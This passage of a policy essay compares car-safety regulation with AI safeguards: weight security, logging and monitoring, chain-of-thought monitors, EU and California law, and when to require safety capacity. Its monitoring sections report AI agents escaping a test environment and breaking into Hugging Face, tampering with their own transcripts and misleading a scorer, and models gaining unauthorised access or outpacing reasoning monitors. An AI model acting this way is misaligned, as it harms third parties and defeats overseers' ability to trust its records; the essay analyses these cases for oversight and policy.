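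Gan's model of racing labs gives a rough idea of how much delay by itself might matter. Suppose stronger security slowed a lab's research by a tenth, so that an 18-month race took it 20 months. With Gan's baseline figures, if one of three labs slowed down alone, it would lose about 2.75 percent of everything it has at stake for each month of delay, or roughly 5.5 percent over the two months. If all three slowed down together, each would lose about 0.5 percent over the same two months. The one-tenth slowdown is an invented figure, and real delays could be larger or smaller. But the comparison suggests that most of the loss comes from acting alone, which supports Anthropic's argument for common rules.

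### The case for waiting, and the reply from lead time

Developers have good reasons for not running at SL5 today. It would slow them down, nobody has shown that it works for a large commercial AI service, and the danger may not yet justify it. Anthropic's August report rated the risk of its models helping to create new chemical or biological weapons as low, though with substantial uncertainty. According to the security blog, some models whose weights anyone can download are as capable as Mythos 5. If so, an attacker would gain little by stealing Mythos 5. AI may also soon do much of the software work that better security requires, so waiting could make that security cheaper.

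Many in the American industry also argue that the United States needs a lead over China so that it can be careful later, and that expensive security would give this lead away. Harjas replies that a lead is worth little if a rival state can steal the model behind it. He goes too far in suggesting that one theft would erase the American advantage, because the thief would still need enormous computing power to run the model widely and train its successor. But he is right that poor security is one way to lose a lead, so a company can't treat security only as something that slows it down.

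The arguments for waiting to run at SL5 are also much stronger than those for waiting to prepare for it. An isolated data centre doesn't slow any researchers until they move in. Building one costs money, but Anthropic has enough after its record public offering. AI may write security software quickly, but it is less likely to speed up construction, new hardware manufacturing or staff vetting. A company that began preparing in December 2026 would finish in 2028 or 2029 on Thiergart and colleagues' timetable, or at the end of 2031 if it took RAND's five years. If it waits until a model plainly needs SL5, it will have to stop work for years or continue without the protection.

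Preparation could still be wasted if the design of secure hardware changes or models never become dangerous enough to need it. That is a reason to start with the parts that take longest and that almost any design would need, such as sites, power supplies and trained staff. Anthropic's research projects are a step in this direction, but they are still far from a finished building.

### What the law requires

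Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for the models and their physical infrastructure. The European Commission gained the power to enforce this a year later. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply. A company that signs it must set a security goal stating which attackers it intends to stop, and these must include insiders, outside attackers without state backing, and any others the company expects.

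The Code then lists measures to meet the goal, such as a register of every device and place that holds unreleased weights, encryption, and background checks on people who could get access. Companies may use other measures that achieve the same ends, and may phase measures in as their models become more capable. The Code doesn't set a RAND level. The protection it requires against states depends largely on whether the company expects states to attack.

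California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against insiders and outsiders. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million. The law sets no minimum level of security, so a company with modest plans can comply by describing them accurately and carrying them out.

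The Code asks companies to report a serious security breach, including the theft of weights, within five days, but SB 53 counts stolen weights as a critical safety incident only if the theft leads to death or injury. If a foreign agency copied a model and kept it for later use, the theft would not meet that definition.

Companies acted on basic protection before either the European law or SB 53 applied. The White House promise, Anthropic's first policy and its activation of ASL-3 all came earlier, though by May 2025 developers knew the European duty was coming. Commercial interest helps to explain this, because the criminals and corporate spies ASL-3 is meant to stop also threaten a company's own property. The laws have not led to stronger protection, because neither clearly requires it. Anthropic made SL4 a recommendation for the industry less than two months after SB 53 took effect. Penalising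 companies for breaking their own published plans could encourage them to promise less, but Anthropic gives a different reason for the change and handles its SB 53 duties in a separate document.

SL5 does not yet exist as a working safeguard, so its absence is not deferral in the full sense, but companies can defer the long preparations for it. RAND said in 2024 that companies needed to begin investing immediately, and more than two years later the leading developers said they were still working towards protection against states.

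## Recording and monitoring what automated systems do

A company can find out that someone has copied its model weights, or that its own software has misbehaved, only if it keeps records and somebody checks them. *Monitoring infrastructure* means the systems that record what an automated system does, flag dangerous behaviour and report incidents. It is probably the easiest safeguard to defer. Unlike a brake, a record doesn't stop a crash, and it helps only later, when somebody uses it to correct a fault. Monitoring also costs money every day for storage, computing and reviewers' time, and the records can help a court or regulator prove that the company was at fault.

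A good record helps victims trace harm to its source and sue, so it raises *s*, the share of the harm that the firm pays for. The carmaker in the worked example pays for a fifth of $150 million of harm, or $30 million. If a recorder raised that share to two-fifths, the lessons from it would have to halve the harm, to $75 million, for the carmaker to break even, even if the recorder were free, while society would gain from any reduction in harm.

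Records can also clear the company that holds them if the driver had overridden the automation, as in the Tesla crash into a Texas house. But a company deciding whether to install a recorder can't know whether the records will clear it or implicate it.

### What American cars have to record

An event data recorder stores data such as a car's speed in the seconds around a crash. US law does not require cars to have one, but NHTSA estimates that 99.5 percent of 2021 models do. A federal regulation lists the data that any installed recorder must store, and the list does not include whether the car was steering itself.

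After the fatal Tesla crash at Williston, the NTSB made three requests in 2017:

- H-17-37 asked the Department of Transportation to define the data that investigators need to understand what an automated system did before and during a crash.
- H-17-39 asked NHTSA to use that definition as a benchmark, so that new cars with automation would capture the data and investigators could readily obtain it.
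- H-17-40 asked NHTSA to set a standard reporting format, and to make carmakers report crashes, incidents and the miles driven with automation switched on.

The NTSB's account of the next nine years is unusually complete:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2020 | The NTSB rated the government's response to all three requests unacceptable |
| 2021 | NHTSA ordered makers to report certain crashes involving partial automation |
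| 2022 | NHTSA proposed longer recordings, and the NTSB objected that the proposal ignored automation |
| Autumn 2024 | NHTSA planned a first step towards a rule on automation data |
| December 2024 | NHTSA lengthened recordings from 5 to 20 seconds and raised their frequency from 2 to 10 readings a second, but added nothing about automation |
| 2025 | NHTSA dropped the planned rule on automation data |
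| March 2026 | The NTSB closed all three requests as "unacceptable action" and replaced them |

In April 2026 the NTSB sent NHTSA replacement recommendations. In H-26-3 it asked NHTSA to require new partly automated cars to record whether the automation was available and switched on, what warnings it gave, and any faults in it or in related systems such as AEB. In H-26-2 it asked for equipment that tells the manufacturer when such a car has had a serious crash.

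Since July 2022, new car models in the European Union have needed a recorder that stores what every safety and accident-avoidance system was doing in the 30 seconds before a crash. The rule has covered all new cars since July 2024. It covers automatic steering and adaptive cruise control, so the NTSB thinks it captures much the same information, though it does not mention partial automation. Carmakers that sell in Europe have had to build such recorders, so technical difficulty is a poor explanation for the American delay.

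### Crashes that Ford did not know about

Because no American rule covered automation data, Ford decided what its BlueCruise cars would record. In the San Antonio crash, the module that ran BlueCruise recorded nothing of the collision. Ford suggested that the car had suddenly lost power, but police footage showed its hazard lights still flashing, and investigators never found the cause. A separate data stream from the car to Ford stopped five and a half minutes before the impact.

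In Philadelphia the module worked, but Ford had designed it to keep only the last two seconds before a crash. A car at 72 mph covers about 210 feet in that time. Another car, just ahead of the Ford, had swerved around the stopped vehicles, and the recording was too short for investigators to fully establish whether that car had blocked the view of them until the last moment. This matters for judging BlueCruise because even an attentive driver has little time to react to an obstacle that suddenly comes into view.

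Investigators knew where both drivers had been looking because the driver monitoring system stored five seconds of data in its own memory. Ford had to get a special tool from the supplier to read it. Without Ford's help, neither the police nor the NTSB could have established that BlueCruise was on.

Ford learned of the San Antonio crash nearly two weeks later, from a post on an online forum. It learned of the Philadelphia crash after about a month, when the NTSB asked about it. Its cars regularly send data to the company, but the data doesn't include whether an airbag has inflated.

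This ignorance also weakens NHTSA's 2021 order, which requires a maker to report a serious crash if partial automation was in use in the 30 seconds before it. A maker can only report crashes that it knows about. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 incidents, about 85 percent of the total, while Ford reported 35. Tesla learned of 83 percent of its incidents from data sent by the cars.

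Part of the gap in reported crashes may reflect how much people use each maker's system and how well it works. But these systems are also common outside Tesla. Among a group of other makers that accounts for 80 percent of American passenger vehicles, more than half of the 2023 models could steer and control their own speed. The NTSB concluded that these other makers' crashes are probably underreported. The order therefore makes the company that records crashes best look the most dangerous, and gives the others little reason to improve their records.

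Better records would mainly benefit people outside the company that pays for them. The NTSB used Ford's data to show how easily a brief glance could reset a driver monitor, a finding every maker of such systems can use.

### The parts of an AI company's monitoring

AI companies make similar choices about what to record, but for far more events than a carmaker. Their monitoring has five main parts, most of which have a rough equivalent in cars:

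| Part | What it does | Nearest equivalent in cars |
|---|---|---|
| Logs of use | Store what users asked and what the model answered or did | Event data recorder |
| Misuse detection | Flags conversations that look harmful, usually automatically | Driver monitoring system |
| Oversight of internal use | Checks models that the company is testing or using for its own work | Data from prototype cars |
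| Incident reporting | Informs the authorities or the public after something goes wrong | NHTSA's 2021 order |
| Outside assessors | Let independent experts examine the records | NTSB investigators |

Misuse detection shows how the costs arise. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that Anthropic has used since June. After each response, the system adds a short instruction asking Claude to assess the conversation's safety. Claude then states whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves and whether Claude refused, and scores the conversation's priority for human review.

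The method takes little extra computation because Claude has just processed the conversation and the results are still in the computer's memory. In a hypothetical example, a separate monitor might have to read a 10,000-token conversation (tokens are the word fragments that models process), while self-assessment adds perhaps 100 tokens.

Self-assessment flagged 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger classifier had marked as potentially harmful, and 94 percent of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1 percent. Because this compares two automated systems, it does not show how much both missed. Since June, the method has also uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other monitors had not found, which is good evidence that it works and a reason not to rely on any one monitor.

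Even a 1 percent error rate can create a lot of review work. Suppose 1,000 of every million conversations are harmful. A detector with the same rates would flag 780 of them, along with about 9,990 harmless ones, so roughly 93 percent of its flags would be false alarms. If a person spent five minutes on each flag, a million conversations would need about 900 hours of review. Priority scores let reviewers start with the most serious cases, but people may then never look at the rest.

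No AI company appears to have published the total running cost of its monitoring. OpenAI committed in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) to put significantly more computing power into monitoring. That computing power could otherwise train models or serve customers, so the cost rises whenever capacity is scarce.

### Monitors that read a model's reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, as they work. A second program can read this text and raise an alarm if the model appears to be planning something it should not do. The method is useful only as long as the model writes down the reasoning that matters.

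That condition is becoming less dependable. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey, who heads the relevant work at Anthropic, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Anthropic's interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a model, have therefore turned to monitors that inspect its internal activity directly. Some already run in Anthropic's production systems, but Lindsey cautions that such monitors are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) is similarly cautious about monitoring as a whole. In its *Technical primer* (2026), AISI describes many monitoring techniques as new, with poorly understood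 limits, and expects that some of the most useful could get worse as AI develops.

Imperfect monitors are still worth running, particularly if they fail in different ways. But their limits give a company a legitimate reason to hesitate before spending heavily on one design, much as carmakers had before the airbag was ready. The company should still store logs in the meantime, because a better monitor can later search only what was recorded.

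### The test that OpenAI was not watching

AI agents are models that carry out long tasks on their own. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity problems left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an online library of AI models and datasets. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI did not know for a week that its agents were responsible. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI found the connection on 20 July, after one of its own security tools raised an alert.

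OpenAI had already seen agents getting out of their test environment in late May and let the evaluation continue, according to *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted staff to suspicious activity, and they decided the test did not need to stop (Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*).

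OpenAI already had stronger monitoring for its public products, but it ran the models in this test without the same safeguards. After the breach, it ran its production review system on some of the records and found that the system would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) also quotes the company's conclusion that its current monitor of written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Both findings are OpenAI's own judgements, and an incident is easier to recognise after studying it, but the company had the means to notice much sooner.

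The case comes close to deferral because the safeguard existed, the hazard had appeared weeks before, and OpenAI extended its monitoring after a serious loss. But the case lacks evidence that anyone proposed monitoring the test and was refused, or that cost was the reason. Staff may simply have trusted the barriers around the test.

Companies also have little commercial incentive to monitor internal tests. Customers complain when a public product misbehaves, but nobody outside the company uses a system during an internal test. If the test goes wrong, the harm may fall on a third party, as it did with Hugging Face.

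Anthropic has disclosed incidents similar to OpenAI's. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recounts three, made public on 30 July, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. A mistake in an outside evaluator's set-up had given them internet access. In a separate test by AISI, Claude Mythos 5 had permission to use the internet but took a series of unauthorised actions there. In all four cases, the evaluators had intentionally switched off the model's cyber safeguards to measure what it could do. Sabin reported a similar disclosure by Meta.

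Anthropic has since changed how it contains and monitors its models. According to a summary on its *Alignment* page, in October it also published examples of unintended actions during its own everyday use of Claude.

These disclosures exposed OpenAI to legal scrutiny. In August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company, and attorneys general in other states asked it to preserve its internal documents. A company that kept fewer records than its rivals would have less to hand over. A duty to keep records removes that advantage.

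### Letting outsiders read the records

OpenAI asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate the agents' behaviour. They received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and published a 91-page analysis. METR called the arrangement an excellent precedent. But the investigation depended on what OpenAI had kept and chose to share, and OpenAI limited it to events between 7 and 13 July. The investigators could not question the main model involved, which OpenAI said was unavailable even to its own researchers.

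Investigators also had to consider whether the records were complete. According to Henry, METR found that the agents had made small alterations to about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated, and it could not rule out better-hidden ones. OpenAI found no case where such an attempt had changed the logs its own monitors read. The two findings may be compatible, but the difference shows why investigators need an original copy of the log that the monitored system cannot change.

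Both companies have since made outside access more permanent. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* set out a plan to give independent evaluators access comparable to that of Anthropic's internal risk assessors. It also proposed publishing regular measurements of how well the company oversees its agents' actions. In October, Anthropic announced that six METR staff now had access much like an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

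OpenAI followed in mid-November with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

Publication makes these arrangements stronger than the White House Accord's audits, whose results the companies may keep private. But the companies still chose the assessors, agreed on the terms and can presumably end the arrangement. NTSB investigators don't need a carmaker's invitation, but even they needed Ford's help to read its data. A right to investigate is therefore much more useful when the law also specifies what the company must record.

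### Duties to log and report

The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 both deal with incidents, but only the AI Act has a detailed logging duty. That duty applies to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who can borrow money.

| | EU: high-risk systems | EU: most capable general-purpose models | California: frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs | The system must record events automatically, and companies must keep the logs for at least six months | Developers must track and document serious incidents | No general duty to keep logs |
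| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 10 after a death and 2 after serious disruption of critical infrastructure | "Without undue delay"; the Code of Practice sets limits of 2 to 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Who receives the report | National authorities | The European Commission's AI Office | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| Start of the main duties | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 | August 2025 | January 2026 |

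These laws cover harm to the public better than they cover failures inside a company. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the July breach probably falls outside the AI Act's reporting rules, because the Act exempts testing before a product goes on the market. That exemption makes sense for a model that stays in a laboratory, but much less sense for one that attacks another company during testing.

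SB 53 goes somewhat further into companies' internal affairs. Large developers must regularly send the state a summary of how they assess catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Except in evaluations designed to provoke such behaviour, they must also report a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. They must report a loss of control only if someone is killed or injured, which apparently did not happen in July. It is debatable whether the agents' attempts to mislead an automated scorer met the deception test.

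A duty to report incidents also does little if companies record little, because they will then have little to report. The NTSB found this weakness in NHTSA's order to carmakers. SB 53 largely leaves each company to address the problem in its own safety plan.

### Europe's postponement

The AI Act's duties for stand-alone high-risk systems were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. A month before other parts of the Act took effect in 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Siemens, Philips and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year "clock-stop". Euronews' *Europe's top CEOs call for Commission to slow down on AI Act* (2025) reported that they wanted it to cover high-risk systems and general-purpose models. The Star's *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules* (2025) listed Airbus, Lufthansa and Mercedes-Benz among the 46 signatories, who argued that complex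 rules threatened Europe's ambitions in global competition.

Pressure came from governments as well as businesses. European leaders had called for simpler regulation since late 2024, and the US Vice President, JD Vance, had attacked EU regulation as "excessive" in February 2025. Out-Law News, a legal news service, described proposals by the Polish government that included postponing parts of the Act. Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door* reported that the Commission at first declined to offer a general grace period. The Commission proposed a narrower delay in November 2025.

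The new law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original compliance date. EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a Council press release, gives the new dates:

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| Built into another product | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

The companies got part of what they had asked for. The duties for general-purpose models started on time in August 2025. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes, the law rolled back nothing that was already in force. It also banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent or images of child sexual abuse.

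In the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lawmakers officially blamed late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. This is reasonable, because a company can't easily prove that it complies when nobody has finished the standard or appointed the body that will check. The companies' letter was not among the official reasons, but it came first, and those reasons do not rule out its influence.

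The delay covers all of Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3 of the Act, including the logging requirements, according to *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, a guide by the law firm Steptoe. The duty to report incidents is in a different chapter, but it applies to high-risk systems, and the section that defines those systems is among those postponed. The reporting duty will therefore probably have little effect before the new dates.

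Keeping logs for six months seems to need less guidance than proving that a system is accurate or fair, so lawmakers could probably have let the logging duty begin on time. Instead they postponed the whole group of requirements, as NHTSA has proposed to do with automatic braking. Steptoe advised companies to use the extra time to prepare. But companies that had already spent money to be ready by August gained little over those that waited, which may encourage more waiting before December 2027.

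### Privacy, trade secrets and unread records

Privacy is a serious objection to logging what people say to an AI model. Users ask about illnesses, marriages and legal trouble, and a store of those conversations is valuable to thieves, employers and the police. Thirty seconds of data from a car's safety systems reveals far less. A company can reduce this risk by deleting ordinary conversations quickly and keeping only the flagged ones for longer, but a model that assesses every conversation still examines private material.

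The privacy objection is much weaker for agents that a company tests or uses internally. Their logs mostly record what software did to other software, and the company can tell staff that it monitors their work systems. The models OpenAI monitored least were therefore among those for which the privacy objection was weakest.

Internal logs can reveal trade secrets, such as how a company trains its models, and show where its security is weak. This justifies keeping the logs confidential and making some redactions in published reports, but it is a poor reason not to record at all, or to withhold the records from an assessor who has agreed to protect them. Readers of a redacted report can't tell whether a missing passage would have helped an attacker or embarrassed the company.

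False alarms do the most damage when they automatically stop something. If monitoring halts a long test every few hours for no reason, researchers will want it switched off, as drivers did with the seat belt interlock. Flagging problems for later review is less annoying, but the review may come too late.

Companies can also collect records that nobody reads. Küsters points out that finding dangerous behaviour in one agent's record is very different from raising an alarm across millions of records. OpenAI's experience only partly supports this, because its tool raised an alarm on 27 June and the people who looked into it let the test continue. Better detection would not have helped unless someone had been willing to stop the test. Still, METR and Redwood could not have worked out what the agents had done without the stored transcripts.

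## Should safety capacity be required before it is needed?

A company can store logs cheaply in case somebody needs them later, but other kinds of safety capacity cost a lot, take years to build and may never be used. A government that requires them early could make companies pay for capacity that proves unnecessary, while waiting could leave people unprotected when the danger comes.

### Weighing the two errors

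In an invented example, an AI company needs four years and $1.2 billion to build a highly secure data centre and train its staff. The company expects one year's warning before its models become dangerous enough to need it. If it waits for the warning, the protection arrives three years late. Building in a hurry then costs $2 billion, and each unprotected year causes $5 billion of harm. The example ignores interest.

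| | The need arises | The need never arises |
|---|---|---|
| Build early | $1.2 billion | $1.2 billion |
| Wait | $17 billion | Nothing |

If the chance of need is 10 percent, waiting costs $1.7 billion on average, so building early is better by half a billion. More generally, early building pays when

**P × D × Y > K**

- *P* is the chance that the need arises.
- *D* is the harm in each unprotected year.
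- *Y* is the number of years by which the safeguard would arrive late.
- *K* is the cost of building early, minus what the company could expect to spend on building later.

In the example, *K* is $1.2 billion minus a tenth of $2 billion, or $1 billion. Small changes to the other figures can reverse the answer:

| Change to the example | Expected harm avoided | Net cost of building early | Better choice |
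|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.5 billion | $1.0 billion | Build early |
| 5 percent chance of need | $0.75 billion | $1.1 billion | Wait |
| Three years' warning | $0.5 billion | $1.0 billion | Wait |
| 1 percent chance of need, but $50 billion of harm a year | $1.5 billion | $1.18 billion | Build early |
| $50 billion of harm a year, but four years' warning | None | $1.0 billion | Wait |

Whether to require safety capacity early depends first on *Y*, the gap between lead time and warning. If the warning is as long as the lead time, nobody gains from building early, however severe the danger. If the warning is much shorter, the decision depends on the likelihood and size of the harm, and estimates of those can differ a hundredfold. Lead times and building costs are easier to estimate, so a government can at least find out which safeguards would arrive late.

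If a company pays for only a fifth of the harm, waiting costs it an average of $0.5 billion, well under the $1.2 billion cost of building safety capacity now, so it waits. That is the reason to consider requiring the capacity by law.

### How much warning there might be

AI could become dangerous with less warning than its steady progress suggests. In Gan's scenario of an 18-month race, the labs take about 15 months to make the first half of the progress from the starting model to the final one, and three months to make the second half. Gan assigns three quarters of the total danger to those last three months. A company that waited until the halfway point to start building safety capacity would have only about three months left. These figures are assumptions about one scenario, but the pattern follows from AI speeding up its own development.

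Tests may also fail to show when safety capacity is needed. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues found that models can increasingly tell tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go undetected until after release. People also do not always act on the warnings they get. OpenAI had about seven weeks between its agents' first escapes from their test environment and the July breach of Hugging Face.

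Delay also makes a technology politically harder to control. David Collingridge described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma and Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes his central claim that while a technology is easy to change, nobody can foresee the need, and by the time the need is plain, "change has become expensive, difficult and time-consuming". This is partly because of retrofit costs and partly because people organise their work and money around a technology. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains that these people then have an interest in keeping the technology as it is, and obstruct attempts to control it.

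The Collingridge dilemma supports both sides of the argument. A technology is hard to change once it is widely used, which is a reason to act early. But its effects are hard to predict before then, which is a reason to expect early action to address the wrong problems. Collingridge's answer was to favour decisions that people can correct later. Safety capacity fits that advice fairly well, since a company with a secure site or a full set of logs can still decide how to use it.

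As with the two carmakers, a requirement also means that no company falls behind its rivals by paying for the safeguard. But this applies only to rivals bound by the same law, and a California or US law doesn't bind a Chinese developer.

### Knowledge that protects every later model

Safety research is a kind of capacity too, and the case for starting it early doesn't depend on a construction schedule. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, treats safety knowledge as a stock. Each month of research adds to it, and the whole stock reduces the danger from every model that comes afterwards. The monthly hazard is

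**(danger of using the current model + danger of training a stronger one) × e^(−Z)**

where *Z* is the stock of knowledge. With 5 percent of its computing power on safety, a lab adds about 1.03 to *Z* in a year, which cuts all later hazard to 36 percent of what it would otherwise be. Quadrupling the safety share speeds up learning by only half. Gan assumes that half of the learning at the 5 percent share needs no dedicated computing power, and that the rest grows with the square root of the share.

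Raising the safety share early lowers the hazard more than raising it late. Suppose a lab quadruples its safety share on the first day of the 18 months, taking the computing power from its customers so that its models still arrive on the same dates. By month 15, when the most dangerous stretch begins, the hazard is about 48 percent lower than it would have been. If the lab waits until month 15 to make the change, the hazard is unchanged at that point and only 12 percent lower by month 18.

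In Gan's calculations, the safety share varies over time, with more of the spending early on. Customers give up 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the race, equal to about two months of average service. In return, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent in a less dangerous scenario. For the same loss of services, slowing capability research as well would reduce the chance of catastrophe by less than one additional percentage point.

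It is less clear whether the computing power for safety should come from serving customers or from capability research. Taking it from customers causes a smaller loss if the computing power used for capability research can serve them as soon as the race ends, because slowing the research would delay that gain. But when research uses more than about 64 percent of a lab's computing power, taking it from research causes the smaller loss. In one leading lab's 2026 accounts, at least 73 percent of spending on computing went to uses other than serving paying customers. On those figures, the computing power for safety should come from capability research.

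The weak point is the assumption that a month of safety research yields as much early as late. Stronger models might do the research far faster, or lessons from today's models might not apply to their successors. Gan acknowledges that the advantage of early spending can disappear if safety research becomes more productive quickly enough. That is a reason to save some effort for later, but a lab can't know in advance how much its later models will help or whether it could trust them.

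### How an early rule can fail

An early rule may require the wrong thing. The clearest example from cars is the federal airbag test, which led to the deaths of children and short drivers. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, notes that it is hard to tell which AI policies are likely to work and which could do harm. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan give the older example of encryption. The US government restricted exports of encryption software and proposed that makers build in a "backdoor" that would let officials read private messages. Courts and later officials rolled the restrictions back. Encryption went on to make online banking and shopping possible, and a compulsory backdoor would have made both less secure.

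That danger is smaller for capacity than for a finished device, because stored logs, like seat belt anchorages, don't tie anyone to one design. Gan also tested what happens if a regulator fixes a constant division of computing power before anyone knows how productive safety research will be. The result was nearly as good as choosing the best constant division afterwards, unless the safety work also made models more capable. So a fairly crude rule can still be mostly effective, at least for something as general as research effort.

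Forecasts can fail as well. Bengio and colleagues think it plausible that AI progress up to 2030 could slow down, continue as it has or accelerate dramatically. With such a wide range, nobody can name the year in which a safeguard will be necessary. The need may come sooner than expected, but capacity can also be built too early. If the data centre in the example cost $100 million a year to keep ready and the need came ten years later, the net cost of building now would double to $2 billion, and waiting would be better.

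Fixed costs are hardest on small firms. A $10 million monitoring system adds 10 percent to the cost of a model that cost $100 million to train, but only 1 percent for a model that cost $1 billion. Legislators can exempt smaller developers, as California has done, but then the requirement doesn't apply if a small developer builds something dangerous.

AI users might offset safety gains as Peltzman's drivers did, by checking a system's work less carefully because they know somebody monitors it. There seems to be no good measurement of this. The labs in Gan's race gave back between a quarter and a third of the gain from better safety methods by speeding up. In the data centre example, losing a third of the benefit would lower it from $1.5 billion to $1 billion, which only matches the cost. Offsetting can therefore outweigh a marginal case for building early, but not a strong one.

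A bad early rule might also turn the public against later ones, as the seat belt interlock did. AI law is too young to offer a real test. The nearest case is a California bill that failed.

### Calling regulation "premature"

In February 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to test these models for the ability to cause catastrophic harm, take reasonable steps against any such ability they found, and be able to shut down any model still in their possession.

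Much of the opposition was about timing. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, objected in a letter to "premature requirements based on underdeveloped science" (House Science Committee, 2024). She wrote that the standards and tests the bill relied on did not exist yet, and that there was little evidence that advanced models could cause mass casualties. Eight of California's members of Congress took the unusual step of opposing a state bill, arguing that methods for understanding and regulating AI were still at an early stage (San Francisco Chronicle, 2024).

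Others objected to the economic effects. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm that invests in technology companies, told Wiener the bill would hinder innovation and investment and weaken American leadership. Opportunity Now's *Silicon Valley Reps* quotes Representative Ro Khanna, who supported legislation in principle but thought this bill would punish small businesses and individual entrepreneurs. Lofgren also worried about small firms, which often build on models that larger companies give away. She expected those companies to stop if the law held them liable for what others did with the models.

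Wiener (2024) answered in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* that a legislature that waits for completely clear standards will never legislate. The bill referred to official guidance and industry practice so that its requirements could change as the science improved. He also corrected Lofgren about the shutdown duty, which did not apply once a developer had released a model for others to run. This correction left her point about liability for misuse largely unanswered.

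Four professors supported him in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), calling the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation". They accepted that the nature and timing of the risks were uncertain, but argued that being unprepared would be irresponsible if the risks turned out to be real. They also noted that large developers had already promised many of the same measures.

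Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", but objected that the bill picked out models by their cost and size instead of how people used them. He warned that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, and that the public might feel safer than it was.

Both sides made predictions, and more than two years later some of them can be checked:

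| Who | Prediction in 2024 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lofgren | Companies may leave California or withhold models there | The veto prevented a test. OpenAI and Anthropic are still based in the state under the weaker SB 53 |
| Lofgren | Developers will stop releasing open models | The veto prevented a test. The best open models in July 2026 were Chinese, according to Rescorla |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Investment will suffer | The veto prevented a test. Anthropic has raised a record $81 billion under SB 53 |
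| Newsom | Small models may be as dangerous as large ones | Unsettled. The July breach involved a leading developer's agents |
| Bengio, Hinton and colleagues | Rejecting the bill will look more clearly mistaken within a year | In 2025 several developers added safeguards because they could not rule out that new models would help novices make biological weapons |
| Bengio, Hinton and colleagues | Catastrophic risks could emerge within years | AI agents have broken into another company's systems, but no known AI incident has caused mass casualties |

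The opponents' economic forecasts were never tested because the law they concerned never took effect. SB 53 is a poor substitute because technology industry lobbying had weakened it before it passed, as Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*. Lofgren did have one real example, Meta's recent decision to withhold an advanced model from Europe because of the rules there. Wiener had a better one for California, where companies had also threatened to leave over the state's privacy law but stayed.

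The professors' forecast about the next generation of models holds up fairly well, although "more evident" is an easy standard to meet. The developers who added safeguards against biological weapons in 2025 did so without SB 1047, which gives the bill's opponents some support. Neither side has yet been proven right on the larger question of catastrophe.

The July breach then exposed a gap in SB 53, the narrower law. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that state officials judged the breach to be below the law's reporting threshold. Wiener said that Newsom should have signed the original bill, SB 1047. It is doubtful whether that bill would have prevented the breach. OpenAI could already stop the test, but its staff chose not to after the June alert. A legal duty to test for dangerous abilities and guard against them might have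 made the staff more cautious.

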